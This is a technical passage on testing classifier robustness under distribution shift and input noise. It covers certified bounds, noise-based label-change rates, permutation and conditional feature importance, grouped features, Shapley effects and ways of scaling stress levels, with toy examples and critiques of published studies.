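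A limit on the average move also allows more damage than the same limit on each record. If each toy record can move by at most 0.25, only the label of the record at 4 can change. If the average move is limited to 0.25, an attacker can move the records by a total of 1.25, which is enough to change two labels by moving the record at 3 up to 4 and the record at 4 down to 3.75. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* proves in general that the worst loss under an average limit is at least as large as under the same limit on every record.

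### Certificates for whole distributions

A certificate is a proven limit on the damage that any shift of a given size can do. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, derive one for an average budget. They charge the attacker a price $\gamma$ for each unit of movement, and find the most that the attacker can gain from record $i$ after paying:

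$$\phi_\gamma(x_i)=\sup_{x'}\big\{\ell(x')-\gamma\,c(x',x_i)\big\},$$

where $c$ is the cost of the move, often the squared distance. This definition means that a record's loss after any move is at most $\phi_\gamma(x_i)$ plus $\gamma$ times the cost. If the average cost is at most $\rho$, averaging over the records gives

$$\text{average loss}\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_i\phi_\gamma(x_i).$$

This upper bound holds for every penalty weight, so the analyst can choose the weight that gives the lowest bound. Sinha and colleagues show that this lowest bound equals the worst possible loss when the loss and transport cost functions are continuous.

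For example, suppose the loss in the toy data is 1 when a label changes, the cost is the plain distance, and the average budget is 0.25. At a price of 1, the record at 4 is worth 1 to the attacker, because the smallest downward move changes its label. The other records are worth nothing, because changing their labels costs at least as much as it gains. The limit is $0.25+0.20=0.45$. An attacker who must move whole records can change only 40% of the labels, but if each record stands for many people, the attacker can move only some of them and reach 45%.

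Finding each record's worst point is NP-hard for the most common type of deep network, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Sinha and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using smooth networks and a large penalty for moving a record. The quantity to maximise then has a single peak, which a computer can find by repeatedly moving uphill. The large penalty limits the method to small to moderate shifts. The method also requires a smooth loss, and a count of errors isn't smooth, so the certificate doesn't directly bound the error rate.

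Sinha and colleagues designed the method mainly for training, which then takes five to ten times as long as usual, but the inequality also holds for a fixed classifier. Assigning an infinite transport cost to changes in the other features can again confine the shift to the chosen ones.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, bound the change in accuracy directly, with a method that works for any classifier. They add random noise to each record before classifying it. The noise makes nearby records hard to tell apart, so the classifier gives them similar label probabilities. Suppose the probability of any given label differs by at most $\psi(d)$ between two records at distance $d$. If a shift moves the records by an average of $\epsilon$, the average difference in probability is at most the average of $\psi(d)$. Kumar and colleagues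 choose a concave $\psi$, which rises ever more slowly as $d$ grows, so this average, and therefore the change in the noisy classifier's accuracy, is at most $\psi(\epsilon)$.

For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\psi(\epsilon)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation can change the accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and a shift of half a standard deviation by at most 20.

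The same argument applies to the share of records with a given label, where it also covers reweighting. Reweighting the toy data to a mean of 4 moves the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of 1 and raises the original classifier's share of label 1 from 0.40 to 0.72. With noise of standard deviation 2, the certificate limits the change to 0.20, and the actual rise is from about 0.35 to 0.51. But the noisy classifier is a different classifier, which gives label 1 to the record at 5 only 69% of the time, whereas the original always does. An analyst studying an existing system therefore gets no certificate for it unless its owner agrees to add the noise.

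Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds. One version, which randomly kept a single colour channel of each image, had a certified accuracy of 87.1% however large the colour shift, probably because their colour shift multiplies each channel by a factor and then rescales the image. With only one channel left, the rescaling cancels the factor.

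They also certified accuracy against attackers who are limited only in the average size of their perturbations, and so can perturb images that are hard to attack less than others. As they point out, the guarantee covers overall accuracy and not any particular prediction, so it would not help the insurer defend a single decision. They say the method needs a distance with a fixed formula, which may not suit shifts such as changes in weather or in users' preferences. In 2023, Wu and colleagues published a framework for certifying deep networks against real-world shifts.

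### Random noise instead of an attacker

Most errors in records are not deliberate. Thermometers are imprecise and people round their incomes. For such errors, what matters is how likely a label is to change, and not whether an unlucky combination could change it. Scher and Trügler define the robustness of a prediction as the probability that it stays the same when realistic noise alters the record. Their test has three steps:

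1. Describe the noise that could affect this record, using expert knowledge.
2. Draw many noisy copies of the record.
3. Count how many get a different label from the original.

The expected label-change rate is the proportion of changed labels, averaged over all records. If the noise in the toy data is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, the record at 4 changes its label half the time and the others almost never do, so the rate is 0.10. An attacker with the same budget achieved a rate of 0.40.

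Scher and Trügler argue that the distance to the nearest change of label, a common measure of adversarial robustness, is not a valid substitute for this probability. For example, suppose a lender accepts applicants only if their income and savings each exceed a minimum, and each figure contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. An applicant who is 1 unit above both minimums has a 29% chance of rejection. One who is 1 unit above the income minimum but far above the savings minimum has a 16% chance, although the nearest rejection is also 1 unit away.

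They compared the two measures on two standard datasets, one describing iris flowers and the other radar signals from the ionosphere, using 10,000 noisy copies of each test record. The measures gave partly different results for which predictions were most robust. For the irises, the results also depended on whether the noise was correlated across features.

Scher and Trügler's most realistic test used a neural network that predicts from ten weather variables whether visibility at the airport of Graz, Austria, will be below 10 kilometres. The weather dataset includes ten alternative estimates for each hour, so they could calculate how uncertain the variables were at that hour and how the variables' errors were related. Many predictions had a robustness close to 1, and none was below 0.5, so no prediction was more likely than not to change.

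That last result doesn't show that the predictions were especially reliable. If the noise is symmetric around the record and the boundary between the two labels is straight, the noise can move the record across the boundary at most half the time. A robustness below 0.5 is therefore possible only where the boundary bends or has several parts. The result does suggest that the boundary was fairly simple near the test records.

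Scher and Trügler also say that their sampling method is bound to fail when there are many features, because it would need too many samples to explore the space around a record. This seems too pessimistic, because with 10,000 samples the standard error of the estimated probability is at most 0.005, however many features there are. However, it is harder to describe the noise realistically when there are many features, and estimating the probability of very rare label changes takes more samples.

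### Noise in credit data

*Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, 2024) compares several ways to generate the noise. The standard version adds normally distributed noise to each numerical feature, with a standard deviation equal to a small percentage of the feature's own. The noise has the same correlations as the data, so features that usually rise together tend to be perturbed in the same direction. An adaptive version adds less noise where records are dense and more where they are sparse.

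Prakash and colleagues tested three models that predict whether Taiwanese credit card customers will default: a generalised linear model, XGBoost and a neural network. They made 100 noisy copies of each test record and calculated the root mean square change in its prediction, then averaged these values over the records. The table gives the results for numerical features with 5% noise. Lower values mean more stable predictions.

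| Model | Correlated noise | Independent noise | Correlated adaptive noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear model | 0.422 | 0.378 | 0.118 |
| XGBoost | 0.521 | 0.456 | 0.159 |
| Neural network | 0.499 | 0.426 | 0.149 |

Correlated noise moved the predictions 12% to 17% more than independent noise. Each customer in the dataset has six monthly bills, which are highly correlated. Correlated noise pushes them all in the same direction, while independent changes partly cancel. The adaptive version reduced the effect by about 70%, so the choice of noise mattered much more than the choice of model.

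This noise barely changes the feature's distribution. Independent noise whose standard deviation is 5% of the feature's raises the feature's variance by only 0.25% and leaves its mean the same. A test that compared only the marginal distributions before and after would hardly detect it.

The models' ranking by stability depended on which features received noise. When Prakash and colleagues changed only the categorical features (sex, education and marital status), XGBoost was the most stable and the neural network, which relied more on these features, was the least. Prakash and colleagues preferred XGBoost overall because it was the most accurate on both the original and the noisy data and not much less stable than the others.

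Categories have no natural distance between them, so Prakash and colleagues treat two categories as close if their average default rates are similar. University graduates defaulted 23.5% of the time and people with only a high school education 25.6%, so switching a record from one to the other counts as a small change. Unlike randomly shuffling a feature's values, this method uses only combinations of categories that occur in the training data. But two groups can default equally often for different reasons, and a classifier may treat them very differently, so a change that is small by this measure can have a large effect.

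Prakash and colleagues also added noise to one feature at a time to find which features the instability came from. With 2% noise in the most recent bill, XGBoost was much less stable than the other models, and its predictions rose and fell in small jumps as this bill increased. They suggest that requiring predictions to move in only one direction as a feature rises could make the model more robust.

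The study measured how much the models' numerical predictions changed, not how often the predicted labels did. A large change far from the threshold for rejecting a customer can leave the decision unchanged, while a tiny one near the threshold can reverse it. The same noisy copies would have been enough to calculate how often the labels changed.

### Error as the noise grows

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, increased the noise in steps from zero to one standard deviation of each numerical feature. At each step they estimated a limit that the network's error stays below with 95% probability, and divided that limit by the error without noise. They measured error with the mean squared error for numerical predictions and the Brier score for classifiers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted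 probabilities and the true outcome.

They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each dataset's results and derived a robustness index from the curve's shape. In the table, noise affects all numerical features, and a higher index is supposed to mean greater robustness.

| Dataset | Noise at which the error limit is twice the original error | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths by year | 0.05 | 0.99 |
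| Flu vaccination rates | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | more than 1 | 0.28 |
| MNIST digits | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The index is misleading because Levene and Harris rescale every curve to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them. It ranks the network for cancer deaths first, although that network's error doubles at a lower noise level than any other network's. The heart disease network comes fourth, although its error never doubles in the tested range. At a noise level of 0.41, the error limit for cancer deaths is about 18 times the original error, but this looks like a small rise after rescaling because the fitted maximum is 242 times the original error.

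The noise level at which the error doubles is easier to interpret, but it depends on the original error. The MNIST network started with a Brier score of 0.014, and the heart disease network with 0.106. Even after doubling, the MNIST network's score is far better than the heart disease network's score without noise. The heart disease test also left 19 of the 28 features unchanged because they were categorical. For a classifier, plotting the label-change rate against the noise level would avoid dividing by the original error.

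### When the noise is unknown

Analysts often don't know what form the noise will take. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, therefore search all the allowed noise distributions within a budget for the one that gives the classifier the lowest probability of keeping a correct label. They prove that this probability lies between the adversarial worst case and the robustness under any particular allowed noise.

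In the toy data, noise can change more labels if it may depend on the record. If the noise must have the same distribution for every record and stay between −1 and 1, it can change at most 20% of the labels on average, for example by always adding 1. The worst-case noise of this kind is therefore a common shift. If the noise may differ between records, it can push the record at 3 up and the record at 4 down, which changes 40% of the labels. Wang and colleagues prove that with no restriction on the noise, the worst-case noise is exactly as damaging as an adversarial attack.

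To search for this noise in images, they trained a second neural network to produce a mixture of normal distributions, while keeping the classifier fixed. They tested four types of image classifier on three datasets, allowing each colour value to change by up to 16 on a scale of 255. All results are for images that the classifier originally labelled correctly. For the ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10, 97.2% of predictions stayed correct under uniform noise, 95.3% under normally distributed noise and 76.3% under the least favourable noise they found. No predictions stayed correct under AutoAttack, a strong standard attack.

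Across the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset, between 83% and 97% of predictions stayed the same under uniform noise, and between 52% and 87% did under the least favourable noise found. At most 0.02% stayed the same under AutoAttack, so a classifier can be robust to random noise but not to adversarial attacks. Which of two classifiers is more robust can also depend on the type of noise. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 kept more of its predictions than the larger ResNet50 under uniform noise, but fewer under the least favourable noise (76.3% compared with 86.8%).

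The search that Wang and colleagues used did not find the most damaging noise, so their estimate is not conservative, although they call it that. Noise that can depend on the image should be at least as damaging as noise that cannot, because it can also be the same for every image. In their tests on ResNet18, 84.2% of predictions survived the image-dependent noise, but only 73.3% survived the noise that was the same for all images. The true minimum for image-dependent noise must therefore be at most 73.3%. Without the limits imposed by the mixture of normal distributions, that minimum would be close to zero, because unrestricted noise can do as much damage as an attacker. The reported figures show how harmful some noise can be, but a regulator should not treat them as guaranteed minimums.

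### When the data change the adversarial risk

Adversarial robustness also depends on the distribution of the data, as Ding, Lui and colleagues showed in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019). They altered images while keeping the content recognisable, and trained new networks on each version. One alteration increased the saturation of the CIFAR-10 images by pushing colour values towards their minimum or maximum. The accuracy of normally trained networks hardly changed up to a fairly high level of saturation.

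Networks trained to resist attacks gave very different results. At that level of saturation, their accuracy under attack rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while their accuracy on unattacked images fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Making the images brighter or darker also changed the accuracy under attack. Ding and colleagues considered two explanations, that saturated images leave attackers less room to change colour values and that saturation moves the classes further apart, but neither fully accounted for the results. They concluded that a training method that produces robust networks on one dataset may not do so on a slightly different one.

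Their experiments don't show how the adversarial risk of a fixed classifier responds to a shift, because they retrained the networks each time. In the toy data, with a budget of 1, the weighted adversarial risk falls from 0.40 to 0.19 when reweighting raises the feature's variance from 2 to 3 and keeps its mean at 3. The classifier and the records stay the same, but the records at 3 and 4 together lose more than half of their weight.

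## Dependent features and groups of features

Older loan applicants have usually spent more years in their current job, so an analyst who simulates an older population has to decide how to treat years in the job. Reweighting the applicants raises the average years in the job along with the average age, because each weight applies to a whole record. Changing only the ages leaves each applicant's years in the job unchanged. Permutation, a common way to measure how much a model relies on a feature, shuffles the ages among the applicants, which removes the link between the two features. The three methods can give very different results for the same classifier.

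### One classifier, three results

Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.8. A classifier gives label 1 when the second feature is above 0 and ignores the first, so the baseline share of label 1 is 0.50. An analyst wants to raise the first feature's mean by one standard deviation.

One can write the second feature as

$$X_2=0.8\,X_1+0.6\,Z,$$

where $Z$ is standard normal and independent of $X_1$. Entropic projection shifts the distribution of $X_1$ to a mean of 1 without changing its spread. The weights depend only on $X_1$, so this equation still holds in the reweighted data. The mean of $X_2$ therefore rises to 0.8, its variance stays at 1, and the share of label 1 rises to about 0.79. Transport adds 1 to every value of $X_1$, which this classifier never uses, so the share stays at 0.50. Permutation also leaves it at 0.50, but it doesn't shift the feature's distribution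 at all.

| Method | Mean of first feature | Mean of second feature | Correlation | Share of label 1 | Records whose features differ by more than 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.2% |
| Reweighting | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.2% |
| Transport | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 5.7% |
| Permutation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 15.7% |

The last column is a rough measure of how many unusual records each method produces. Such records are about a hundred times as common after permutation as in the original data.

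As with the income curves, reweighting estimates the labels a changed population would receive, while transport shows which features the classifier uses. Both methods would give a share of 0.84 for a classifier that relied only on the first feature. For one that ignores it, reweighting gives 0.79 and transport gives 0.50, so only transport clearly distinguishes the two classifiers. But a lender forecasting how many older applicants it will accept needs the reweighted estimate of 0.79.

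The figure of 0.79 is correct only if the second feature keeps its old relation to the first. If the lender attracts older applicants by advertising to people who have just changed jobs, years in the job may not rise with age. Reweighting can represent this case too, because the analyst can set both means. Raising the first mean to 1 while holding the second at 0 returns the share to 0.50 but increases the Kullback-Leibler divergence from 0.5 to about 1.39.

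An analyst can't tell from the data which assumption is right. Raising the first feature by 1 should also raise the second by 0.8 on average if the first causes the second, but should leave the second unchanged if the second causes the first. Scholbeck and colleagues note that causal questions need assumptions from outside the predictive model, such as a diagram of which variables affect which. An analyst who is confident that the first feature causes the second can raise the first by 1 and the second by 0.8. The share is then 0.79 again, but the test now also gives a label-change rate, which is 29%.

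### Why preserving the copula is not enough

Il Idrissi and colleagues preserve the copula because they think the dependence between features carries useful information and keeps the altered data plausible. Preserving it rules out permutation but doesn't settle the choice between reweighting and transport. Both preserve the copula in the example, and their results still differ by 29 percentage points.

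Changing a feature can pair different values even if the ranks stay matched. In the original data, records whose first feature is 1 have a second feature that averages 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so about 91% of them get label 1. After the analyst adds 1 to every first feature, the records at 1 are the ones that were at 0. Their second feature averages 0, so only 50% get label 1. Similarly, adding ten years to every applicant's age preserves the ranks but gives the 40-year-olds the job histories of 30-year-olds.

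Reweighting on the first feature keeps the figure at 91% but changes the distribution of the first feature at a given value of the second. No method could shift the data and keep both conditional distributions, because in this example the two together determine the joint distribution.

### Permutation and quantitative input influence

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the records, runs the fixed model again and measures how much the average loss increases:

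$$\text{importance}_j=\frac1n\sum_i \ell\big(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)-\frac1n\sum_i \ell\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big),$$

where $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is record $i$ with a shuffled value of feature $j$. For a classifier, the loss can simply count errors. The share of a label is a poor measure here. In the Gaussian example, shuffling the second feature changes half of all labels but leaves the share at 0.50.

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, generalise this idea. They replace a feature's value with an independent random draw from its marginal distribution and compare some quantity before and after:

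$$\iota(j)=Q(X)-Q(X_{-j}U_j).$$

The record $X_{-j}U_j$ has feature $j$ replaced by the draw $U_j$. The quantity $Q$ might be the share of women who get a positive label, the label of one person, or the gap in positive labels between two groups. A further measure, averaged over individuals, is the expected rate of label changes under the random replacement.

The motivating example is a moving company that hires people who can lift heavy weights. Men are better at this on average, so gender correlates with being hired even if the classifier ignores it. If it does ignore gender, replacing each woman's recorded gender with a random one doesn't change any hiring decisions, but replacing her lifting ability with a random value raises the number of women hired. The distinction matters legally because a company may be able to defend selection by strength as a business necessity.

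To show that correlations can't make this distinction, Datta and colleagues trained classifiers with and without gender as a feature. They used the Adult income data and a survey of young Americans that records arrests. The figures below are for logistic regression.

| Dataset | Gender used as a feature | Correlation of gender with predicted label | Influence of gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Yes | 0.218 | 0.036 |
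| Adult income | No | 0.215 | 0 |
| Arrests | Yes | 0.265 | 0.135 |
| Arrests | No | 0.253 | 0 |

The correlation barely changes when the classifier loses access to gender. An influence of zero doesn't mean that men and women get similar results, since other features can stand in for gender. In one income classifier, marital status had more influence than sex on the gap between men's and women's predictions.

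Their definition also allows other replacement distributions. Drawing the new values from a shifted distribution would test robustness to a change in distribution, but it would still break the link with the other features.

### What happens where there are no data

Shuffling one feature breaks its link with the features it depends on, so the model is tested on records unlike any in its training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling pregnancy status in data that include gender produces records of pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

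They tested the consequences in a simulation with ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a numerical outcome

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\text{noise}.$$

Hooker and Mentch trained models on 2,000 records, repeated this 50 times, and averaged the importance rankings. When all the features were independent, linear models, random forests and neural networks ranked them correctly. They then linked $x_1$ and $x_2$ through a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.9. The forests and neural networks now ranked these two above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, whose coefficient is larger. The linear models still ranked the features correctly.

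A smaller simulation explains the forests' mistake. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ was highly correlated with it, so the records lay along a diagonal. Shuffling $x_2$ can produce a record with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, which falls in an empty corner. Each tree predicts the average outcome of the training records in the same rectangular region. A region that reaches into this corner may contain training records with low values of both features, and the tree then predicts a low outcome although the true one is high. The forest's prediction therefore depends on $x_2$ in the corner, and shuffling makes an irrelevant feature look important. Neural networks' predictions away from the data instead varied widely between networks trained in the same way.

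As in the earlier debate about explaining classifiers, one can defend the result because the forest does use $x_2$ in the corner. This matters if such records could arrive. A broken sensor that returns random but typical readings has exactly the same effect as permutation, so a hospital that fears this fault should test for it. For an ageing population, though, the result mostly reflects arbitrary effects of training in regions where no applicant will ever fall.

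Hooker and Mentch discuss several remedies, some of which retrain the model without the feature or with its values shuffled. In a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when they retrained a random forest on the shuffled data. Retraining is useful for choosing features because it shows whether other features can replace the lost information, but it can't show how an existing classifier will behave.

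### Replacing a value with one that fits the record

Conditional sampling keeps the model fixed and avoids impossible records. The analyst draws each new value from the feature's distribution given the record's other features. In the Gaussian example, the new value of the second feature is 0.8 times the record's first feature plus fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.6.

Conditional sampling is limited as a robustness test because the new records have the same joint distribution as the old ones, so the expected share of each label cannot change, whatever the classifier. Only measures that compare individual records, such as the label-change rate or the error rate, can change. The classifier here depends only on the second feature, yet conditional sampling of that feature changes about 28% of labels, compared with 50% under permutation. The 28% falls towards zero as the correlation approaches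 1. Conditional sampling measures what a feature adds to the others, so it can give a low score to a feature on which the classifier relies completely.

It also requires a model of the dependence between features. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose a fairly simple one:

1. Convert each feature's values to the values of a standard normal distribution with the same ranks.
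2. Predict the converted feature from the others, and shuffle the prediction errors among the records.
3. Add the shuffled errors to the predictions and convert the results back to the original scale.

The conversion keeps new values inside the observed range, whereas shuffling errors on the original scale can produce values outside it. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new records follow the original distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula. A second version uses knockoffs, which are artificial features built to imitate the real ones and their dependence. In the ten-feature simulation, both versions came close to the correct values for linear models and neural networks but were less accurate for random forests.

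They also applied the methods to 506 records of Boston house prices. In their linear regression with interactions, shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots increased the mean squared error by about 220, which is the feature's importance. The variance of the prices is only 84, so shuffling it made the model far worse than predicting the average price for every house. Shuffling the errors instead reduced the importance to about 0.72, while the knockoff version reduced it only to 54. The feature's actual importance is quite uncertain because these two corrected values differ 75-fold.

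Extrapolation had little effect on the random forest in this dataset, as expected, because each of the forest's predictions is an average of observed prices and so stays within their range. The regression's predictions can fall outside that range. The same paper found that SHAP, which also combines features from different records, made the regression predict about −$1 million for a house worth $8,800.

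*Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta et al., 2015) avoids modelling the dependence between features. It counts how often changing one feature changes the label, but only where the changed record also exists in the data, so every record it uses is real. With many features, however, there may be no two records that differ in only one of them, as the paper acknowledges, and then there is nothing to count.

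### When features matter only together

Testing features one at a time can miss large effects even if the features are independent. Suppose a classifier has two binary features and gives label 1 when they differ. This is the exclusive-or rule. If the features equal 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, independently, the share of label 1 is

$$S=p(1-q)+q(1-p)=\tfrac12-2\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\big(q-\tfrac12\big).$$

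The product is zero whenever either probability is ½. If both bits start fair, raising $p$ alone to 0.9 therefore leaves the share at 0.50, as does raising $q$ alone. Raising both to 0.9 reduces the share to 0.18. Raising one to 0.9 and lowering the other to 0.1 increases it to 0.82, so testing a group also requires choosing the direction in which each probability changes.

The label-change rate gives an earlier warning. If the analyst raises $p$ to 0.9 by changing the first feature from 0 to 1 in 40% of the records, the predicted label changes in all of those records, half in each direction.

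Real classifiers also respond to combinations of features. Datta, Sen and Zick examined 19,537 people in the Adult data and found that, for more than half, replacing any single feature at random never changed the predicted label. They give the example of a rule that selects only people who are both old and rich. Changing only the age or only the income of someone young and poor has no effect, but changing both does.

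They therefore define the influence of a set of features by drawing new values for the whole set from its joint distribution. Features in the set still depend on each other but no longer depend on the other features. Grouped permutation importance does this by applying the same permutation to every column in the group.

A group's importance can be smaller or larger than the sum of its members' importances. If the original labels count as correct, shuffling either bit in the exclusive-or example raises the error rate from 0 to 0.50, and so does shuffling both together. Adding the separate effects would count the same errors twice. When a model's output is the sum of the two correlated Gaussian features, however, shuffling either one causes a mean squared change of 2 in the output, while shuffling them together causes one of 7.2. Hooker and Mentch give the general formula for linear models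 and note that none of the single-feature measures they discuss can recover the joint importance.

### Dividing the credit

Sobol indices extend to groups of features. The index $S_G$ of a group $G$ is defined like the first-order index, with the group's features in place of a single input. In the exclusive-or example, the index is 0 for each bit alone and 1 for the pair.

An analyst may still want one number per feature. Shapley effects provide it by adding the features one at a time and crediting each with the increase in the index. Since the credit depends on the order, they average it over all orders. With $d$ features, the effect of feature $j$ is

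$$\phi_j=\sum_{G\not\ni j}\frac{|G|!\,(d-|G|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(S_{G\cup\{j\}}-S_G\big).$$

In the exclusive-or example, whichever bit is added second accounts for all the variance, so each bit has an average of ½. Shapley effects always sum to 1 if the features determine the output, even when the features depend on each other. Ordinary Sobol indices are harder to interpret for dependent features because, as Scholbeck and colleagues note, the division of the variance may no longer be unique.

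But the averaging doesn't resolve the dispute about dependence. In the Gaussian example, the classifier ignores the first feature, but that feature predicts about 44% of the variance in the label. Its Shapley effect is therefore 0.22, and the second feature's is 0.78. Datta, Sen and Zick apply the same averaging to their random replacements, which never give an ignored feature any influence, so the first feature would get zero. They favour the Shapley value because it is the only rule that satisfies a few reasonable conditions, such as equal credit for interchangeable features. Those conditions only constrain how the credit is divided, so they don't determine whether an ignored feature should get credit for predicting the label.

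The credits also omit information that a robustness test needs. Each bit's credit of ½ shows that the bit matters, but not that shifting one bit's distribution alone leaves the share unchanged, while shifting both distributions cuts it to 0.18.

### Choosing groups and paying for them

Some groups are obvious, such as six monthly bills, the columns that encode one category, or all readings from one scanner. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) focuses on user-defined groups, but suggests that a data-driven method may suit highly correlated features with no natural grouping. It also presents a stepwise search for good combinations of groups. Large groups tend to score higher, so the paper proposes dividing a group's score by its number of features.

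Grouping features by correlation would never put the two bits of the exclusive-or example in the same group, because they are independent. For a robustness test, it seems more useful to group features that could plausibly shift at the same time, whether or not they are correlated now. For instance, a recession would affect incomes, savings and employment together.

Dependence also affects which group shifts are plausible. In the Gaussian example, raising both means by 1 requires a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.56. Raising one and lowering the other requires 5, because few records in the data combine a high value of one feature with a low value of the other. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance is 2 for both shifts because, as Il Idrissi and colleagues note, it is the sum of the squared distances for the separate features when the copula stays the same. This simplifies the calculation,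 since the analyst can solve each feature's problem separately, but the distance does not reflect that one combination is much more unusual than the other.

The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of features. The 14 features of the Adult data form 91 pairs and 16,383 groups of any size. Testing each pair on a grid of 21 stress levels per feature would take about 40,000 altered datasets. The 784 pixels of an MNIST image form 306,936 pairs. At the speed Bachoc and colleagues reported for single pixels, reweighting for every pair would take about an hour. Changing the pixel values instead would require about three billion new predictions to test a single shift of each pair on 10,000 images.

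Random sampling makes Shapley values practical to compute, because the analyst averages over some of the orders instead of all of them. Datta, Sen and Zick used 37,000 samples to explain one person's label in the Adult data. This took about 7 seconds for logistic regression and 9 for a decision forest, but 42 minutes for a support vector machine, a classifier that compares each new record with many training records. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If each of the 91 pairs has a 5% chance of showing a spurious effect, four or five pairs will show one on average.

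Engineers often reduce the work by screening inputs with a fast method before applying a slower one. Scholbeck and colleagues recommend this practice to machine-learning researchers. The inputs that are kept depend on the screening measure. Screening by the share of label 1 would discard both bits of the exclusive-or classifier, while screening by the label-change rate would keep them.

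## How large a shift to test, and how precisely its effect is known

A lender can say that its classifier is more sensitive to age than to income only if it has shifted the two features by comparable amounts. Raising each mean by one unit doesn't achieve this, because one unit is a year for age and a dollar for income. Dividing each change by the feature's standard deviation removes the units, but the standard deviation doesn't describe skewed distributions such as income very well.

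Bachoc and colleagues designed a stress scale that runs from a feature's 5% quantile at level −1 to its 95% quantile at level 1. The scale is easy to explain, but equal levels don't mean equally large changes to the distribution. The table gives the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence needed to reach each end of the scale.

| Shape of the distribution | Level 1, in standard deviations | Divergence at level 1 | Level −1, in standard deviations | Divergence at level −1 |
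|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.64 | 1.35 | −1.64 | 1.35 |
| Uniform | 1.56 | 2.00 | −1.56 | 2.00 |
| Exponential | 2.00 | 0.90 | −0.95 | 2.02 |

An exponential distribution has many small values and a long tail of large ones. Moving its mean to the 95% quantile takes less than half the divergence of moving it to the 5% quantile, so the two halves of its curve are not really comparable. Features with many identical values are also a problem. For example, most people in the Adult data have no capital gain, so the 5% quantile is zero, and level −1 would give no weight to anyone with a gain.

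Two shifts with the same Wasserstein distance can also have very different Kullback-Leibler divergences. Suppose two normally distributed features have the same unit but standard deviations of 1 and 3. Adding 1 to every value moves both distributions by a 2-Wasserstein distance of 1, but the divergence is 0.5 for the narrow feature and only 0.056 for the wide one. Gauchy and colleagues use a similar example to argue against the Wasserstein distance, because the change in the narrow feature is much easier to detect from a sample. This is a good argument when the shift represents doubt about an assumed distribution, since a large error would already have been noticeable in the data. It is weaker when the shift represents a faulty instrument, because a thermometer that reads one degree too high does so however much the patients' temperatures vary.

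### The common Gaussian scale

Another proposal is to put all features on one scale before shifting them. The analyst replaces each value with the value of the same rank in a standard normal distribution, adds a constant $\delta$, and converts the result back to the original scale. Gauchy and colleagues object that the same $\delta$ can still produce very different Kullback-Leibler divergences for different distributions. As an example, they plot the divergence for a uniform and a triangular distribution, both between −1 and 1.

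This part of the objection seems to be mistaken. By their own formula, a record whose converted value is $s$ has the likelihood ratio $\exp(\delta s-\delta^2/2)$. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio under the shifted distribution, where $s$ has mean $\delta$. It is therefore

$$\delta\cdot\delta-\frac{\delta^2}{2}=\frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

for every continuous distribution. The difference in the plot must come from something else, such as numerical error or a different perturbation.

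The objection does hold for equal changes in the original mean. For small shifts, the smallest divergence that produces a given change in the mean is about the square of that change divided by twice the variance. The triangular distribution has half the variance of the uniform one, so the same change in its mean requires about twice the divergence.

Gauchy and colleagues also rightly object that a shift on the Gaussian scale is hard to translate back into the original units. The same shift of 1 raises the mean of the uniform distribution by 0.52 and that of the triangular distribution by 0.39. More broadly, they argue that shifting only the mean is arbitrary, since an engineer who doubts an assumed distribution may be as unsure of its spread as of its mean.

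### All distributions at the same Fisher distance

Their alternative is the Fisher distance, which applies to a family of distributions with adjustable parameters. It depends on the Fisher information, a measure of how much a sample reveals about those parameters. For normal distributions with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the length $ds$ of a very small step satisfies

$$ds^2=\frac{d\mu^2+2\,d\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

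The Fisher distance between two distributions is the length of the shortest path between them within the family. Adding 1 to the narrow and wide features above gives Fisher distances of 0.98 and 0.33. This distance doesn't depend on the units or on how the analyst writes the parameters.

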